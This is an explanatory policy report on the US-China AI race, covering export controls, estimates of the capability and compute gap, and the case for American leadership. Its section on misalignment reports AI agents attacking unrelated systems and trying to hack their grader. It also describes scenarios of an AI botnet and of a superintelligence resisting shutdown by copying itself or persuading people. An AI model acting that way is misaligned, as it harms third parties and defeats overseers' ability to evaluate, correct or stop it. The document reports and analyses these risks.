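# US leadership in AI and the risk of a race with China

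## The dispute and the terms it uses

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and Americans in government, industry and research disagree about how hard the United States should press to stay ahead. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon agreed (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). President Donald Trump replied the next day that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

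### Two claims that can both be true

One side of the dispute holds that the United States needs more capable AI than China in order to protect democracies. Very capable AI would strengthen armies, cyber operations, surveillance and industry at the same time. A one-party state that had it first could repress its own people more thoroughly and coerce other countries, and democracies without comparable AI would have to rely on that state's goodwill. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* describes a future in which the United States and its allies lead by 12 to 24 months. The lead is the time between a capability appearing in the best US model and in the best Chinese one. In the other scenario, as summarised by The Decoder, Chinese developers nearly catch up and Beijing expands its AI-powered surveillance and repression.

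The opposing claim is that striving for superiority raises the chance of catastrophe. Racing here means developing AI faster and accepting more risk than one otherwise would, to beat a rival. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers: the rival may pull ahead, the contest may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI they build. Earlier arms races also carried the first two dangers. Loss of control is new, and Rendall et al. think it could threaten human survival.

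The two claims are compatible, since a country can need something that is dangerous to pursue. Amodei (2026) holds both, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that failing to build AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless". According to The Decoder, Anthropic's May paper also warned that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) ties the two claims more closely together, arguing that the assumptions that might motivate a race to superintelligence also make it dangerous. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it would give one state a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others, rivals have a reason to fight to prevent it, and its builders have a reason to doubt that they could control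 it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. He asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The objection is a good one, but it concerns how much a lead is worth and doesn't refute either claim. A lead protects democracies only if the leader controls what it has built, so anyone who takes the danger of losing control seriously should expect less from winning.

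The dispute is over what the United States should do. It could speed up and accept the added danger, slow down and risk China catching up, or seek an agreement under which both countries slow down. It could also try to keep its lead by holding China back, mainly through export controls, which are rules that forbid supplying specified goods, software or services to foreign buyers or require a license to do so. After Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

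### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Current frontier models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The weights determine what output the model produces for a given input, and training sets their values. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, computer code and images, has it predict the next piece, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats a great many times. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks and rewards desired results, such as a program that runs correctly.

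Training and running AI models takes a very large amount of arithmetic. Compute is the computing power used to do it, and specialised chips supply most of it. Rendall and colleagues say the dominant method in AI turns ever larger amounts of data and compute into steadily better performance. Chan (2026) illustrated the cost in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, planned to invest about $53 billion over three years.

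Spending alone does not determine which country leads, because better algorithms (designs for the network and its training) get more out of the same compute. Chinese developers rely heavily on a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for any one fragment of text, so a very large model needs much less compute to run. Developing such designs takes skilled researchers, and China has many. According to Chan, their share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022.

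### Why governments reach for chips

The consultancy BCG (2026) lists six things that a country's supply of AI depends on: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. Most of these are hard for a government to withhold from a rival. Data and algorithms cross borders in published papers or over the internet. China educates its own researchers and has large sums to invest. It also has an advantage in energy, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Chan. The advanced chips that provide compute are easier to restrict, because they are physical goods that officials can count and a few companies in the United States and friendly countries dominate the steps in making them.

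Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips but does not manufacture them. It sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, whose factories build the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. To print the finest patterns on those wafers, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. The short wavelength of EUV light lets these machines print finer lines in one pass, and finer lines fit more computing into each chip. A government with influence over any of these three companies can therefore interrupt the supply of chips, and Washington has used its influence over all three.

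China is trying to build the whole chain at home.

| Step | United States and partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print chips | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, SiCarrier and linked firms |
| Chip factories | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, Hua Hong |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | Huawei, Cambricon |
| AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |

China's weakest step is the factory. Without ASML's EUV machines, SMIC and Hua Hong have to use older equipment that prints with deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength. They print fine lines by making several passes over a layer. Each pass adds cost and another chance of error, so each wafer yields fewer working chips. Chan regards this as China's main bottleneck in the near term, and reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine that is probably years from commercial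 use. The United States is also vulnerable because it depends on factories in Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two powers.

### How capability spreads without chips

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply, which can help a developer that is short of compute. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the questions and answers as training data. Anthropic has reported large campaigns of this kind and attributes them to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented similar campaigns, which Chan says ran through scattered networks of accounts to hide their origin. Chan also cautions that distillation improves a model only up to a point. Chinese laboratories have published their own innovations, which American researchers recognise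 as real, so stopping distillation would not stop Chinese progress.

Capability also spreads through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The American company Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models for its customer service agent. An analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models had two attractions: their cost, and the ability to fine-tune them, which means training a downloaded model further for a company's own purpose. Most of the top American models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and customers pay to send requests to the model. The difference affects control as well as sales, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

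### Self-improvement, misalignment and loss of control

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Programming shows an early form of it. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI models went from barely producing one working line of code to writing most new software at the leading AI developers. By September 2026, he thought this feedback was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Both sides of the dispute can use this point. If the leader's AI does the leader's research, a small lead may grow into a large one, but the same speed leaves people less time to find out what is wrong with each new model.

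Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Reinforcement learning is one source of it, because developers reward what a model does but largely cannot see why the model does it. A capable model may also find unintended ways to collect the reward. The example that alarmed Amodei was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. They hurt no one and did little economic damage.

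Loss of control goes further, in that people can no longer correct or stop the AI system. Nobody has yet seen this on a large scale, so the examples are scenarios. Amodei describes a swarm about as misaligned as the one in the incident but more capable. Within 6 to 12 months, he says, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Defenders would then have no single machine to switch off. Rendall and colleagues expect the problem to worsen as AI systems become more capable. A superintelligent system would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, whatever its aims, because it could achieve almost none of them once it was off. It might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running.

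How likely this is depends partly on the developers. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that it depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. All of that takes time, which a developer in a race may not want to spend.

### Competition between states and between companies

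The phrase "AI race" covers two contests that people often confuse. The American and Chinese governments compete for military and economic power. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and the leading American companies' fiercest rivals are other American companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals, says that American companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race between the United States and China largely a fiction. According to that passage, the real race is among mainly American companies trying to reach artificial general intelligence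 (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

"Fiction" is too strong a word, at least for chips, where Chan compares China's drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project. The word fits AGI better. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and mainly want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, alongside military and security uses. DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, so in China, too, the state and companies have different aims.

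Rivalry between companies can be dangerous even without a foreign opponent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of firms that choose between speed and safety. When the market is small, the firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. The model does not estimate how likely this is in the real world, but it shows that removing Chinese competition would not by itself make American companies careful.

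Companies have had reasons to blur the distinction between their own competition and the competition between countries. Talking points for Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 Senate testimony, cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), described American technology companies as a key national asset and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. OpenAI has argued against certain copyright rules, saying they would hurt the United States in the race with China, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). But the two contests are connected. The US government has awarded military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. And when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the company's abilities with those of the United States more broadly.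 Beijing may well respond to what American companies build even if Washington had little to do with it.

Governments and companies can still want opposite things. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of a new model, GPT-5.6, after a similar directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to its model Fable 5. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that such restrictions departed from the president's strategy for winning the race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic has urged Washington to be tougher on China. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), criticized the company for not advocating dialogue and cooperation instead.

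The distinction affects which remedies could work. A law that binds American developers can slow the race among them without China's consent, though it may reduce the US lead over China. Export controls on chips affect the race between the two countries, but they do not stop Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from racing one another.

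## What a lead in AI is, and how far ahead the United States is

When President Trump says that the United States is leading China in AI, he could mean several things. American companies might make the best models while Chinese factories, hospitals and ministries make more use of AI. A country can also lead in total compute, in its share of the world market or in what its armed forces do with AI. A policy that helps with one of these may not help with the others.

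### Being ahead in what?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence is about which countries develop the most capable models. Domestic adoption is about which countries make the best use of AI in business and government. Global distribution is about whose chips, models and services the world economy runs on. Resilience means staying politically stable while AI changes the economy. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important, partly because the most capable models also attract the most users, but acknowledges that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling cheap, subsidised AI abroad.

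All of the fronts depend on compute, so it is not counted as one of them. Military strength is not counted either, because it depends on the quality of a country's models and on how fast its armed forces adopt them. Anthropic expects a government to be able to field a new AI capability within weeks, and reports that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A timeline of weeks seems optimistic for most weapons. In a discussion of economic growth, Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production. A few weeks is more plausible for cyber operations, where the model performs most of the tasks itself.

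Adoption is harder to measure than model quality. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese businesses, government services and makers of consumer devices widely use open models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo. *别再问追没追上* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the chatbot Doubao led the Chinese market with 155 million weekly users, while ChatGPT was far ahead worldwide. User counts are weak evidence of how much work AI does in either economy.

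Evidence on the use of Chinese models abroad is mixed. The same Huxiu essay cites a Hugging Face report that Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of worldwide downloads over a year. But a download brings in no money, and a company may try a model once and drop it. Anthropic says that large companies still use Chinese open models less than the closed American ones. Fortune (2026) reported in July that American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were quietly adopting Chinese models to cut their AI bills. By December some of those models had lost their price advantage. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost an average of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored lower and cost $5.08.

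Anthropic also concedes that the word "race" is misleading, because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity" and states Anthropic's hope of locking in a lead by 2028. The two ideas are consistent only if leads compound, for example through recursive self-improvement. If they don't, the United States would have to earn its lead again every year, and the size of that lead on any one date would matter less than how long the country could keep competing.

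### The gap in months

Analysts estimate the lead in months by giving American and Chinese models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They then check how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran it on its own servers. It combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty, so that it could compare models on one scale even when their tests differed somewhat. A model that scores 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of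 solving a task.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to end of 2025 | Chinese models and the US frontier | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cyber tasks | about 4 months |
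| Epoch AI | from January 2026 | open-weight and closed models of any country | 4 months on average |

Release dates account for some of the variation, because the gap widens while the follower works on its next model and narrows when that model appears. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025 and scored 145.3 on Epoch's index, slightly less than the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released in April. Alibaba was therefore about five months behind. In November Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0, or 8.7 points more than Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a rise of 8.7 points takes about seven and a half months. The scores are uncertain by several points, so a change of a month or two in the gap may not be real.

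The choice of test matters more. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both solved nearly all of one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 98.6% and 99.5% in CAISI's evaluation. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test CAISI wrote.

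*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern more widely. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The analysis compares open and closed models, not countries, but the strongest open models have lately been Chinese. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in an AI newsletter, suggests a reason the gap is smaller on public benchmarks. Many developers buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and Z.ai has an extra incentive to do well because its scores affect its share price. American developers also train for benchmarks, so this does not explain the whole difference. Still, private tests are a better guide to how well a model handles unfamiliar work.

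In July 2026 many observers concluded that the gap had closed. Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. According to Fortune, Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for at least another six months. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had written that China had caught up.

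Moonshot's own results were more modest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks on which the company had published results. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before, so on these tests K3 was close behind the US frontier.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on difficult cyber tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. A separate test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's software and measured how often each model could exploit one to run arbitrary code on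 the target. K3 never succeeded, while the best American models succeeded 20 times on average. The tests were preliminary and covered only cyber tasks, but governments care a great deal about this capability.

By December the gap looked wide again. Huxiu reported that on 8 December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap between the two countries' best models had been only 4 points, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis had since given more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents. Still, in little more than a month the best American score had risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18, apparently because of new American models.

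In October, between these two findings, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. This percentage cannot be converted directly into a lead in months, because a 3 percent difference on a test that models have almost solved may represent many months of progress on harder work. The better estimates suggest that the United States was roughly half a year ahead in mid-2026, with a smaller lead on everyday tasks and a larger one on difficult new tasks. Its lead has probably grown since.

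### The gap in compute

The difference in compute is much larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more.

For the two countries as a whole, people often quote two forecasts that Anthropic's May paper took from other sources. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The other forecast, from a study, estimated that American developers would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

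The forecasts differ so much because they measure different things. The Huawei figure compares Huawei's yearly output with Nvidia's. It leaves out other Chinese chip designers and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia also sells worldwide, so its output is not all American supply. Chinese developers also use foreign chips, some of them smuggled, and rent computing power in other countries. The 11-fold figure is closer to what matters for AI development because it compares the compute each side can use. But it describes a future with tighter controls, and Anthropic was arguing for those controls when it quoted the number.

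### Turning compute into time

A compute advantage gives a country a lead in time, because a rival with less compute can train an equally capable model later, once AI methods become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model of a given capability takes a sixth as much compute after one year and a thirty-sixth after two.

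Suppose that a Chinese developer has one-eleventh of the compute that went into today's best American model. It cannot build an equally good model today, but it can once methods have become 11 times as efficient. If t is the number of years this takes, then 6^t = 11, and

t = ln 11 / ln 6 = 2.40 / 1.79 = 1.34 years,

or about 16 months. The same formula works for other compute ratios and other rates of progress. The table gives the resulting lead in months.

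| US compute advantage | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 11 times | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| 25 times | 35 | 22 | 17 |
| 50 times | 43 | 26 | 20 |

The lead grows much more slowly than the compute advantage. With sixfold progress a year, doubling the advantage adds less than five months, whether it goes from 5 to 10 times or from 25 to 50. Anthropic's goal of a 12- to 24-month lead would require an advantage of 6 to 36 times. Faster progress also shortens the lead that a given advantage provides, as long as both sides share in that progress.

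That condition is the most important assumption in the calculation. The formula assumes that better methods become available to everyone at once, through publication, copying or independent discovery. If American companies keep their best methods secret, the follower needs longer. Anthropic argues that compute also helps produce better methods, because a developer with more of it can run more experiments. It expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research. If so, the 16-month estimate is too low.

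Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The calculation holds the Chinese developer's compute fixed. If that compute doubled every year, the developer would catch up with today's best model in less than 12 months. The calculation also uses the ratio between the two countries' compute to compare individual models, but American compute is spread over several rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers. If four American companies shared their country's compute equally while China put all of its own into one project, the 11-fold advantage would shrink to less than threefold and the lead to about seven months.

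Seven months is also Epoch's average for the years up to 2025. By the formula, the United States had an effective advantage of slightly less than threefold in that period, far below every estimate of its hardware advantage. Timing may explain some of the difference, since the 11-fold figure is a forecast. Chinese developers may also have used their compute better, obtained more than the estimates include, or saved some through distillation.

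In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, a December post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The homegrown part rests on Chinese chips, researchers and data. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from using American models. They want to know what would happen if American companies slowed down, which can't be predicted from today's gap. China would slow down too, at least partly, if it relies heavily on American models, but it would catch up if it relies on its own work.

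### Is China racing for superintelligence?

China wants to be a leader in AI. In 2017 the government set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). In July 2026 the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started work in Shanghai as part of Beijing's effort to shape the rules for AI worldwide. Chatham House thinks this effort would make little progress without impressive Chinese models. Anthropic says that the government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help China's forces catch up with the US armed forces and eventually surpass them.

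A government can want all this without trying to build superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative prioritises spreading AI through the economy and the state, and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Chan's testimony was consistent with this, and Rendall and colleagues, writing in the autumn of 2026, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also point out that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body that advises Congress, openly proposed a race in 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

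Beijing's aims are hard to infer from its policy because a shortage of advanced chips has left it little choice. DW links the Chinese preference for "good enough" models to American limits on those chips. A government that could not get enough compute for the largest training runs would favour wide adoption even if it badly wanted superintelligence, and it might act differently with plenty of chips.

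China's AI companies are more ambitious, and some talk openly of AGI. Moonshot's K3 is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's largest model. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but it expects each to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage of compute a chief obstacle to better models and blame export controls for it. These companies seem to be moving towards the frontier about as fast as their chips allow.

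Chinese companies are racing to reach the frontier of AI, and their government supports them for economic and military reasons. There is no good public evidence that the government has organised a national project to build superintelligence, but it could start one fairly quickly because the researchers and data centres already exist. The clearest sign of such a project would be an order to the companies to pool their compute, which would also shorten the American lead.

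## The case that the United States must lead

The case for American leadership does not depend on China having already started a national project to build superintelligence. It rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI will shift military and political power towards the countries that have the best of it.
2. It will come soon, whether or not the United States builds it.
3. An authoritarian lead would be far worse than a democratic one.
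4. The United States can keep its lead and would use it acceptably.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If AI barely affected the balance of power, for example, a Chinese lead would be mainly a commercial problem. If only American companies could build advanced AI, the United States could take its time.

### How the argument developed

The best-known early version of this case came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling superintelligent AI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI as soon as 2027. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that China could still catch up, and that a dictator who had it might never lose power. Aschenbrenner wanted American AI companies to guard their secrets far better and to work with the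 armed forces. He proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of superintelligence.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a related "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. A month later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially recommended to Congress its Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The recommendation came within six months of the essay in which a former OpenAI employee had put forward the idea.

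The Trump administration aims to win the race but has not adopted all the means of doing so. In 2025 it published an AI action plan titled *Winning the Race*. It has promised to remove regulatory barriers and promotes exports of American chips and models. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, it has repeatedly loosened controls on capable chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to tighten security as AI improved. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

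Anthropic developed the argument further in 2026. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* warned of AI-powered tyranny, biological weapons, and AI that acts against its developers' wishes. The company published its 2028 scenarios in May, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June. By then Anthropic could point to an existing model, Claude Mythos Preview, that finds and exploits flaws in software, whereas Aschenbrenner had written mostly about weapons that a future superintelligence might invent. Amodei had also described his coalition in more detail. Its members would share chips and chipmaking machines, deny them to adversaries, defend each other with AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. He hopes the whole world will eventually join.

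### Military power and nuclear deterrence

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead and included guided munitions and early stealth aircraft. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the coalition's.

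Amodei goes further, writing that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He suggests that a data centre might hold the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could develop weapons, 10 million work on making drones, and 10 million analyse intelligence. Taken literally, his military comparison fits about five centuries of progress into three years, more than 150 times the normal speed, while Aschenbrenner's implies only about ten times. Neither man derives his figure from anything, so the comparisons illustrate the premise but are not evidence for it.

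In *AI and International Security*, a less dramatic account published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with senior national security leaders. They expect AI to change the balance of power by strengthening or threatening basic functions of the state, such as deterring attacks and understanding what rivals are doing.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of this would let one great power defeat another. His chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A richer or better-armed opponent gains little from its advantage as long as some of North Korea's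 weapons would survive a first strike.

AI would therefore have to enable either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thinks it could do both. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon replies that a first strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden warheads at the same time. That would take thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If an attack has 1,000 independent steps with no backups, and each step has a 99.9% chance of working, the whole attack has only a 37% chance of working.

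The defender can also cheaply make such an attack harder. It can add decoys, send missiles on unpredictable paths, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, they could move to large inland lakes. Rendall and colleagues object that people may be as poor at guessing what a superintelligence could do as gorillas would be at guessing how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be certain, but Fearon's argument is stronger for the foreseeable future. The attacker needs near-certain success against every weapon, while the defender needs only a few to survive, and most of the countermeasures Fearon describes use existing technology.

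But nuclear weapons do not deter everything. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state will bid much more for its survival than for a distant island or a hacked power company. He accepts that the first country to use AI well on the battlefield might seize territory that its opponent considers less than vital, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a possible case. Countries without nuclear weapons would be even more exposed. So a weaker form of Aschenbrenner's premise holds. A lead in AI could decide what happens to Taiwan or to the networks of American companies, but it probably wouldn't let China conquer the United States.

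Slow procurement and production weaken the premise further. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country makes its arms industry more efficient, which depends more on government and society than on AI. China may do well by that standard. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee, as Anthropic's head of national security, that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice as large as America's and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. Chhabra used these figures to argue for faster American adoption, but they also imply that China could get more military strength out of a slightly worse model.

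Miles Brundage replies to this kind of scepticism in another chapter of the same volume. He agrees that procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control may slow adoption. But he expects competition to make such delays intolerable, an argument that is more convincing for hacking than for ships.

### Soon, with or without American companies

The evidence that very capable AI is close has become much stronger since 2024. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade. Amodei bases his shorter forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern of AI models improving as developers add compute. This pattern has held for more than ten years, and he thinks that if it holds for another year or two, his "country of geniuses" will probably exist.

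It is harder to show that this would happen without the United States. China has skilled researchers, abundant electricity and a government that wants to lead. According to Chhabra, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". But part of China's progress depends on American chips and models, so its progress would slow if American companies did. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the talk of a race comes from American companies, and that China may start racing because it believes the talk.

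Defenders of the premise can answer that Chinese dependence affects when powerful AI arrives but not whether it does. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so China would probably reach today's American frontier within a few years even if every American laboratory closed. This is a reasonable answer, but it means giving up part of the premise, because powerful AI is likely to come soon if American companies keep working on it but later if they stop. The argument therefore gives the United States much more reason to stay ahead of China than to build AI as fast as it can.

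### How a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months would normally matter little in military technology, but it could matter much more in AI because of recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner thinks that if the feedback loop is fast enough, a few months could separate AI at roughly human level from AI far above it.

The difference in capability depends on how fast the leader is improving. This table shows how many years of progress at the old pace a given lead would represent.

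| Lead | Progress twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 40 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 10 years | 40 years |
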